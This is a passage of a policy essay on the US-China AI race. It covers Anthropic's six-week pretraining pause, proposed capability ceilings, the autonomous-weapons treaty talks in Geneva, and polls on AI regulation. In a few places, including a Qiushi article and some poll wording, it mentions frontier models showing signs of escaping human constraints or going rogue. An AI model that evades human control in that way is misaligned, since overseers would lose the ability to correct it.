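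These proposals are all voluntary and unilateral. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each day of delay were a day lost to China, six weeks would use up 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

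The real loss is probably far smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks.

Six weeks could shrink that much for two reasons. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so the company loses less than six weeks of progress, and other companies keep working. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have reached some dangerous capability ten days before OpenAI. However long Anthropic waits, it postpones the capability's arrival by ten days at most, because OpenAI will then get there. If OpenAI would have been first, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date unless it also slows OpenAI. Half of the modeled outcomes lie above the median of two to three days, so the postponement could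 be much longer in some cases.

The American lead over China also depends on the best American company, so a delay at one of several close competitors hardly reduces it. Anthropic's delay will therefore do little to help China, despite critics' fears, but it will also give the world little of the extra time that others hoped for. A law that delayed every American company by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by more, and would also reduce the lead by more.

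The delay could do some good even if it postpones nothing, because its stated purpose was to improve security and alignment. Security directly affects the competition with China, since a rival that steals a model's weights gets the model without having to train it. A six-week delay that prevented a theft might protect more of the American lead than it gave up.

Amodei hopes that restraint will spread by example, in what he calls a "race to the top". When new employees chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure may well work among firms in San Francisco that compete for the same engineers, but it gives a lab in Beijing or Hangzhou much less reason to copy Anthropic, since few engineers are choosing between the two.

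### Limits on how capable AI may become

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made their own suggestion that labs agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

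The limits would be voluntary unless a government enforced them. They would also be conditional, but unusually, the condition for lifting a limit would be evidence of safety rather than a rival's failure to observe it. This leaves open what an American lab should do if a Chinese lab declines to join, or joins and then exceeds the limit.

A ceiling can also erase a lead, even if everyone obeys it. Suppose American labs reach the ceiling nine months before Chinese labs and need nine months to show that their safeguards are good enough. By then the Chinese labs have reached the ceiling too, and the lead is gone. A speed limit that slowed both countries in proportion would have preserved it. An opponent who cares mainly about relative gains therefore has a reason to reject an agreed ceiling that doesn't apply to an agreed speed limit. China, as the follower, has the opposite preference, so it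 might accept a ceiling more readily.

Any ceiling needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. (When the probabilities vary, perplexity is one divided by their geometric mean.)

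One advantage of perplexity for an international agreement is that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, and anyone with the weights can run the test on a chosen text. It would not help with models whose weights a lab keeps private. On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and could make it better at hacking, for example, without making it much better at predicting text.

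The table compares the plans by their legal force and by what they ask of China.

| | Limits the pace or level of AI? | Force | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No | Voluntary at Anthropic; Amodei wants governments to require it of others | None |
| Democratic coordination | Yes | Agreement among companies, with government support | Outside the agreement and subject to chip controls |
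| Global coordination | Yes, if governments agree | To be negotiated | A party, with verification |
| White House Accord | No | Voluntary | None |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Yes, at one company | Voluntary | None |
| Amodei's outline of a law | Yes | Binding | Talks sought, but not a condition |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes | Agreement among labs | Depends on whether Chinese labs join |

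Only global coordination requires Chinese participation, and it is the least detailed plan. None of the other plans is a conditional constraint in the usual sense, though such a constraint would have answered Johnson and Trump most directly.

A page from Fudan University in Shanghai summarizes a report proposing a pause that would take effect only if frontier labs in several countries stopped together, under the same conditions and with effective verification. The report's reason was that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

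### Reactions in China

Amodei's September plan drew criticism from people on both sides of the rivalry. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published by the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) agreed with Trump that whoever wins AI wins. China's commerce ministry attacked the essay and, in Stan's summary, called the plan a Cold War script. Chinese state media described the slowdown as an American strategy of containment.

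The Chinese complaint was easier to support from the text. Amodei wanted the United States to withhold chips from China while negotiating with it about safety. From Beijing this looks like a request to accept a permanent disadvantage before discussing restraint. Chinese officials had an interest in discrediting chip controls, so their criticism doesn't show that they would have refused a slowdown without those controls.

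Qi wrote in the Global Times in September that the American argument over slowing down was not a real conflict, because both camps wanted to contain China. This was partly right, since Trump and Amodei both wanted to stay ahead, though Amodei wanted to move more carefully. But the camps disagreed about whether to slow American companies and whether AI might escape human control, and these differences matter a great deal to anyone worried about an accident. A reader in Beijing who saw only the shared aim would also miss that Amodei was asking for talks.

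In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a more worried article, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

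If Chinese leaders believe what Qiushi printed, they have their own reason to slow down. A catastrophe that would hit both countries increases the shared harm from racing, and in the RAND model enough shared harm produces an assurance game. But an essay in a party journal is limited evidence of what leaders believe, since China also wants a larger say in global AI governance and gains from sounding responsible. The essay also placed no limit on Chinese labs, so an American lab willing to slow down only as much as its Chinese competitors still had no slowdown to match.

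## Autonomous weapons: national rules and treaty talks

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself once somebody has activated it. A missile that follows the tank a gunner has picked is semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone is autonomous because it circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it without an operator having picked that radar. Such weapons are decades old, but AI lets them recognize many more kinds of target.

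The United States has had a rule for its own autonomous weapons since 2012, although no treaty specifically restricted Russian or Chinese ones. More than 100 countries now want a treaty that would bind everyone. Opponents of limits have therefore needed one argument against the unilateral rule and a different one against the proposed treaty.

### What the American rule requires

Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A commander who understands how a drone behaves, and sends it to hunt radars in an area where only the enemy has any, may already have exercised enough judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for leaving the phrase unclear.

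Most of the directive concerns procedure. Developers must test a weapon realistically, including against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it.

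Some weapons don't need the senior approvals. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships from sudden attacks, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover mines or cyberweapons, and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it doesn't apply to the CIA or to law enforcement.

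The directive bans no type of weapon. It adds some time and paperwork for the United States, which the waiver reduces, so the premise that the limit slows the home side is weak here. The department can also rewrite the directive at any time. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, called the 2023 text the first major update, while Department of Defense officials described it as "a clarification, not a major change". The 2023 text kept the same sentence on human judgment.

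The Pentagon may make a bigger revision to its policy on autonomous weapons. On June 5, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The deadline passed in early September, and by late that month the administration had not published a new version. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Guidance for setting it up followed two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

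### The complaint that rivals are not bound

Robert Work, then the Deputy Secretary of Defense, said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to hand decisions to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. He didn't propose dropping Directive 3000.09. Hegseth wrote more bluntly in July 2025 that adversaries were producing millions of cheap drones a year while red tape held American forces back. He withdrew several policies that he thought slowed the supply of drones, but he too left the directive in force.

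The same complaint came up in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing to hold back. He later gave the example of a Chinese hypersonic missile that left the United States 90 seconds to respond. Michael is also one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins.

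His example is a good argument for exempting missile defense, which the Pentagon's directive already treats leniently when a system protects a base or a ship. It is a weaker argument against the whole limit, though an official could reply that nobody can list every exception in advance. Anthropic's main objection was that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets. China's conduct doesn't change whether that is true, although it could affect how much unreliability a general would accept. The limit also bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon could buy models from other suppliers. The Pentagon eventually labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

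### The complaint that rivals would cheat

A treaty would remove the complaint that Russia and China have promised nothing. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the President, considered a global ban in its final report of March 2021 and rejected it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work was vice chair. Their argument went roughly as follows:

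1. Governments don't agree on what an autonomous weapon is, so they could not agree on what to ban.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a country is keeping to such a ban.
3. Russian and Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones".
4. A ban would therefore hold back the United States and its allies, who would obey it, and leave their rivals free.

The commission added that American procedures, including Directive 3000.09, were good enough to keep the weapons safe and lawful, and that there was little sign of equally rigorous procedures in rival countries.

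This argument is much harder to answer than Work's in 2016. A Chinese signature would resolve the complaint that China has not signed, but not the fear that China would sign and cheat, and it would make matters worse if it persuaded Americans to relax. That fear was plausible, because the Soviet Union had signed a ban on biological weapons and then broken it.

But it matters how likely the rival is to cheat. Suppose the payoffs are those of the assurance game described earlier. If the chance of cheating is 30 percent, keeping to the ban is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8 on average, and breaking it is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. At 70 percent the values are 1.2 and 1.6. Breaking the ban is better only when the chance of cheating is above one half, so the commission's argument requires cheating to be "likely", as its sentence says, rather than merely possible. The exception is a prisoner's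 dilemma, in which breaking the ban is better at any probability.

The commission urged the United States to declare that only humans would authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same. It accepted that nobody could verify such statements, but thought they could still be stabilizing. This is consistent with doubting other unverifiable promises if the United States wants a human to make that decision anyway, because it then loses nothing by keeping its promise when another country lies. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

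The commission also wanted the government to fund research on verifying future limits on AI weapons, so it considered verification unsolved but not impossible.

### Votes in New York and a declaration in Spain

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its resolutions aren't binding, but they show governments' positions. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes some weeks before the full Assembly.

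| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India |
| Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, Belarus, North Korea |
| Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Russia, United States, Israel |
| Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |

The CADE Project's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists China among the countries that abstained in 2023, and China abstained again in 2025. The United Nations summary of the 2024 session lists three opponents. The 2025 tallies come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous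 weapons*.

Russia voted no every year from 2023 to 2025. The United States did not vote no in 2024 but did in 2025, after Trump returned to office. Russia's position had not changed, so a change in the rival's status can't explain the American switch.

China's position is more ambiguous than its abstentions suggest. Since 2018 it has said it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 paper it described unacceptable weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can shut down and that evolve beyond human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, and a treaty using that definition would formally bind China without restricting nearly all its drones. An American opponent could therefore reasonably object to the treaty even if China never cheated.

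In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a voluntary declaration on military AI. It set out 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and proper testing. Reuters reported that the signatories included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries. The Netherlands signed anyway, which was easier because the declaration had no legal force.

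### Geneva, 2026

The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. It has 128 members and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In early September 2026, an expert group under the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Three weeks later, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia, each with about ten lawyers, had weakened the text on the last day. They removed a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). They also removed wording that the weapons should work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way.

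That is odd if the United States wanted to stay ahead of rivals, because Directive 3000.09 already requires military AI to be reliable. An international version would have placed little extra burden on the United States and put at least some pressure on everyone else. One explanation is that the Pentagon was rewriting the directive at the time and wanted to keep its options open. Another is that American lawyers expected their own country to take the text seriously and Russia to ignore it. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right.

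The full conference met from November 16 to 20. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. A clear majority backed a slower plan to finish by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for a group that supports a treaty, describes how the text shrank.

| Time | What the draft said |
|---|---|
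| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly codifying existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
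| By 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

The conference adopted the last version just before 5 a.m., according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. Countries will keep talking until 2028 about an instrument that may have no legal force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists called it a failure, with better reason, because delegates had already been discussing the subject for more than a decade.

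The opponents' stated reasons had little to do with cheating. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to agree to any negotiations.

Russia's behavior does not fit the commission's 2021 prediction very well. Russia argued past 2 a.m. over the word "negotiate", which a government planning to sign a treaty and ignore it would have little reason to do. Unlike the Soviet Union with biological weapons, Russia refused even to start talks on a treaty, although the treaty would probably have had no inspectors. This suggests that it expected signing to harm its interests in some way. It may have feared embarrassment or pressure from countries such as China and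 India, or it may just have wanted concessions elsewhere. Its refusal also allows American opponents of a treaty, for now, to return to the simpler objection that Russia is not bound.

### What supporters of a treaty reply

A fairly good answer to the commission's objection about definitions is to limit how armies use these weapons rather than what software they contain. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed this in 2021. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and those that target people. For the rest, it would restrict the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require human supervision. Inspectors would not need to decide which algorithms count as autonomous.

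Limits on use are still difficult to verify. Two identical drones can be set differently, one to wait for an operator's order and the other to attack whatever it recognizes. Investigators can often establish what a drone hit and where, which helps with limits on targets and areas, but they can't easily tell whether a person or the drone chose the target. A drone that keeps attacking after jamming cuts its radio link must be steering itself, but an operator may have picked the target before the link failed. That would make the drone semi-autonomous and probably legal.

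Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a technical way to verify human control in a 2013 paper for a campaign group of scientists. Each weapon would record the operator's commands and what the operator saw. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious strike, the army could open the record, and the body could check it against the code. This would let an honest country prove that a human had ordered a particular attack. It would not catch a country that left some weapons out of the system, so it works best when investigators can already link a strike to a country and demand the record.

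A sudden breakout is also a danger. A country with 100,000 drones under human control might convert them all to autonomous operation with a software update, long before anyone could negotiate a new treaty or build a new factory in response. The danger is reduced because a rival could keep similar drones and do the same. The cheater's advantage would then be a few weeks or months of surprise, plus whatever it had learned from secret tests. That could be decisive if the weapon wins or loses a war in the first days, but probably not in a long war of attrition like the one in Ukraine.

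Supporters point out that the law of war has rarely depended on inspectors. Countries agree not to shoot prisoners or bomb hospitals, and the United States doesn't abandon those rules when an enemy breaks them. The best precedent involving a weapon is the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined. It banned the weapons before armies deployed them, and as far as anyone can tell, governments have mostly obeyed it even though it has no inspection system.

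This shows that verification isn't always necessary, but blinding lasers were never very important, since an army without them can still use guns. As with biological weapons in 1969, the limit survived mainly because the weapon wasn't worth much. Land mines are a less comforting precedent. A 1997 treaty bans mines that target people, and Russia, China and the United States never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland did join, but all five left between late 2025 and early 2026, because they border Russia or its ally Belarus and thought they might need mines to stop an invasion. Russia was outside the treaty both when they joined and when they left, but by the time they left they thought the mines mattered more.

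Autonomous weapons seem more like mines than blinding lasers in this respect. They are useful when communications are jammed and against attacks too fast for people to handle, and a country at war is unlikely to give them up on trust. A limit on using them against people would be easier to accept than a limit on using them against missiles or radars, because human supervision is less of a military disadvantage when the target moves slowly.

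The remaining reply is about accidents and depends least on trust. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British plane and an American one while human operators were supervising them, killing three airmen. Scharre warned in his 2018 book *Army of None* that opposing autonomous systems could also react to each other and start or escalate a fight before anyone could intervene, much as trading programs caused a sudden American stock market crash in 2010.

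A country wants to avoid shooting down its own pilots whatever its rival does, which is largely why Directive 3000.09 exists. Testing and human supervision don't need much verification, because a government that skips them endangers its own forces first. An unintended war would also hurt both sides, which moves the situation toward the assurance game. But this reply gives no reason to limit weapons that work as intended, only those that malfunction or behave unpredictably. And a general who is losing a war may decide that even an unreliable weapon is better than none.

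## Who is persuaded: polls and experiments

Most Americans want their country to lead the world in AI, and most also want rules for AI even if the rules slow its development. When pollsters make people choose between the two, more people choose rules in nearly every poll. But the margin can be much smaller when pollsters add that China might take the lead as a result.

### How much people care about the race

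RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans conducted in the spring of 2025. Seventy-two percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Concern about Chinese leadership was almost identical.

The race looks less urgent when people can answer in words rather than numbers. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of the 3,488 adults surveyed from June 22 to 28 called American leadership extremely or very important, and 34 percent called it somewhat important. The two surveys probably don't conflict, since someone who finds a goal somewhat important might rate it a 6. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call leadership extremely or very important, by 54 to 34 percent.

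Competing with China also ranks below other goals. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, and 64 percent, including 54 percent of Republicans, said AI is developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative groups with its own interest in limits on AI, found a similar ranking (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*).

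Politicians who warn about losing the lead assume that voters think the United States is ahead. In Pew's survey only 12 percent thought it was ahead of China in AI, while 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent weren't sure. The argument can still work, because people who think their country is behind may be anxious to catch up. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the technology industry sponsored, 69 percent of 1,978 registered voters were concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI.

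### Naming the price

The most lopsided results come from questions that leave China out. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded after chairing the national commission on AI. By 80 to 9 percent, adults wanted the government to keep rules that make AI safe and protect data, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". In the same survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59 percent of the sample (80 + 79 − 100) must therefore have held both views.

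People may accept slower development in the abstract because they picture everyone slowing down together, so the question doesn't show whether they would accept a Chinese lead. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes the project's second wave, a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults. Its main findings concern use, trust and training rather than the trade-off between slower development and a Chinese lead. Trust in AI had stayed low, and people had become less optimistic about its effects on jobs and the economy.

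Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 86 percent of respondents would make AI companies follow independent safety standards even at the price of slower progress. Only 9 percent were against the idea. Given four options for what American companies should do, 30 percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The poll followed a month of warnings about rogue AI agents.

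The AI Policy Institute, which favors a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. But the wording favored the standards. The survey described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, and the alternative as making users responsible for any illegal activity. Few people would find that alternative attractive, whatever they thought of China. Respondents also preferred standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66 to 21 percent, so they weren't simply choosing the harshest option.

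Other pollsters have named China. In a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025, 8 in 10 favored developing AI carefully to manage risks, and 2 in 10 favored moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This wording gives China as a reason for speed but doesn't say that caution would put China ahead.

Napolitan News Service (2026) described the possible downside of regulation more bluntly in a poll of 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10. It asked whether the bigger risk was "letting companies develop AI programs with limited government regulation" or strict rules "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader". Forty-three percent said limited regulation was the bigger risk, 33 percent said strict rules were, and 23 percent were unsure.

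An older AI Policy Institute poll, which TIME reported in 2024, offered 1,040 people a third option, in which the United States would use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Half chose this, and 23 percent chose building as fast as possible to outpace China. The more popular option would have limited China too, although the question left out how Washington could do that.

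| Who answered, and when | Alternative to limits | For limits | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, September 2026 | Oppose independent standards | 86 | 9 |
| Adults, 2025 | Fastest possible development, fewer rules | 80 | 9 |
| Likely voters, June 2026 | No regulation, users responsible | 78 | 8 |
| Registered voters, December 2025 | Speed, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 |
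| Americans, June 2024 | Speed, to outpace China | 50 | 23 |
| Registered voters, March 2026 | Avoid strict rules that might let China lead | 43 | 33 |

These questions differ in too many ways for us to attribute their different results to China alone. The March 2026 question, for example, asked people to compare risks rather than choose a policy. Still, the argument does best when the question presents a Chinese lead as a result of American rules, and even then it comes second.

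In the largest poll on this trade-off, Change Research, a firm that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, surveyed 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. It asked them to choose between less regulation and stricter AI rules that might mean ceding the lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority chose stricter rules and that more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 voters in March 2025, when the stated drawback was less competitive American companies. A majority in that earlier survey also wanted to slow China's AI development.

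### Blocking state laws

Polls on preemption give a more practical test, because Congress was considering it. In November 2025 YouGov asked 1,000 voters whether Congress should use a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* reports that 57 percent opposed this, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure. Trump voters opposed it by 43 to 25 percent. The institute campaigns against preemption, but the question was fairly neutral, except that mentioning a military bill may have made the idea sound underhanded.

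The institute had found the same three-to-one result in June 2025, also among 1,000 voters. In September it asked 2,000 people (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) whether Congress should put child safety or the AI industry first, and they chose child safety by nine to one. That result is weak evidence about support for preemption, since a person could put child safety first and still want preemption.

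In TechNet's poll, taken in the same month as the institute's third, 75 percent of voters wanted a single national policy on AI. The results are compatible because people can want a national law without wanting Congress to block state laws before it passes one. When the AI Policy Institute separated these positions in June 2026, 50 percent would let states regulate until Congress acts, 20 percent would let them do so indefinitely, and 16 percent would bar them from regulating AI at all.

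### Testing the argument itself

A poll posted no later than July 2024 on America's New Majority Project, the website of a group led by the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. At first, 66 percent favored policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 percent favored policies that allow it. Afterward, 50 percent still wanted limits and 33 percent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

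The lead for limits therefore fell from 47 points to 17. If nobody moved the other way, about a quarter of those who had wanted limits gave up that position. That is a large effect for one message, but it probably overstates the argument's effect in politics. Respondents heard nothing from the other side, and people asked the same question twice can often guess which answer the pollster wants. The poll also had no comparison group that answered twice without the message.

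In the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI. A Chinese signature would do little to reassure these people, so the argument could still persuade them even if an agreement bound both countries.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against several proposals, including a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Experts on each side had reviewed the material. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60 to 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. The arguments for the treaty convinced 74 to 81 percent,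 and 74 percent supported it in the end.

At least 34 percent (60 + 74 − 100) must have found the competitive-disadvantage argument convincing and supported the treaty anyway. Asking only whether the argument was convincing would have badly overstated its effect on the final choice. The consultation ran from July 30 to August 7, 2025, and support for the treaty had fallen somewhat from 81 percent in 2024.

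The same survey measured support for rules on AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring and health care. Majorities accepted the warning that too much caution would hurt innovation, but 79 percent still wanted the programs to pass a government test before use.

The best-known randomized experiment is old. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group then at Oxford, told all participants that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article. One version said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and a third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

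The article about staying ahead changed opinions very little, possibly because the introduction had already told respondents about the race. The Musk article reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent. On average, respondents weakly agreed both with investing more and with cooperating with China, and agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other. A politician can therefore find public support for either policy by asking about it separately.

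In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed anonymous quotations to almost 6,200 people. One was David Sacks's statement that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and remove red tape. Thirty-five percent agreed with it, 21 percent disagreed, and the rest did neither. Forty-four percent agreed with a statement by Senator Josh Hawley that AI works against working people. Sacks's statement doesn't mention China, which may have made it less persuasive.

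### Does it matter to the public whether China is bound?

No published experiment on AI seems to have varied whether participants are told that China is also bound. Researchers could easily test this by describing the same American limit to four randomly chosen groups. They would tell the first that China has no such limit, the second that Chinese law already imposes one, the third that a treaty binds both countries, and the fourth that China has signed the treaty but may be cheating. If support for the limit hardly differed between the groups, whether China is bound would not explain the argument's appeal.

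A seven-country experiment came fairly close to testing the argument. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had 14,239 people choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, relied on governments or companies, and was national or international. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each affected the choice. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation.

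American respondents had no clear preference between national and international rules. If they strongly wanted rivals to share the burden, they would probably have preferred international rules. But an international rule need not include China, and some Americans who like shared limits may distrust international bodies. The result is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't matter to respondents whether the rival is bound.

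Some people do care whether the rival is bound. The research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A focus group can't show how common this view is, but the men who held it seem to have been willing to accept limits if China was bound too, rather than using China as an excuse to oppose them.

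Evidence from other subjects is mixed. In the climate experiment described earlier, news that other countries were failing to cut emissions did not noticeably reduce support for the Paris Agreement. But in a 1982 New York Times and CBS News poll, about seven in ten Americans favored a freeze on both superpowers' nuclear arsenals, while majorities opposed a freeze if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger or if either side could cheat undetected. People probably care more about a rival's conduct when they see the subject as a military contest, so support for AI limits may depend on whether they see AI mainly as a weapon or as a hazard.

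### Why a rival's agreement may not reassure people

In the 1980s psychologists at Stanford, including Constance Stillinger and Lee Ross, asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. Some were told that President Reagan had proposed it, some that Mikhail Gorbachev had, and some that unnamed policy analysts had. The plan was seen as even-handed or favorable to the United States by 90 percent of those who thought it was Reagan's, 80 percent of those who thought it was the analysts', and 44 percent of those who thought it was Gorbachev's. The psychologists called this reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it.

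A later study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues used a real peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Israeli Jews rated it as worse for Israel when they believed it came from the Palestinians.

Reactive devaluation makes it harder to answer the competitive-disadvantage argument by binding the rival. An agreement needs China's consent, and that consent can make Americans suspect that the terms favor China. The suspicion is sometimes reasonable. Someone who can't judge the details of a treaty learns something from knowing who wants it, since Moscow was unlikely to propose terms it expected to harm the Soviet Union. The suspicion becomes a mistake when people can judge the terms themselves and still change their minds because of who proposed them.

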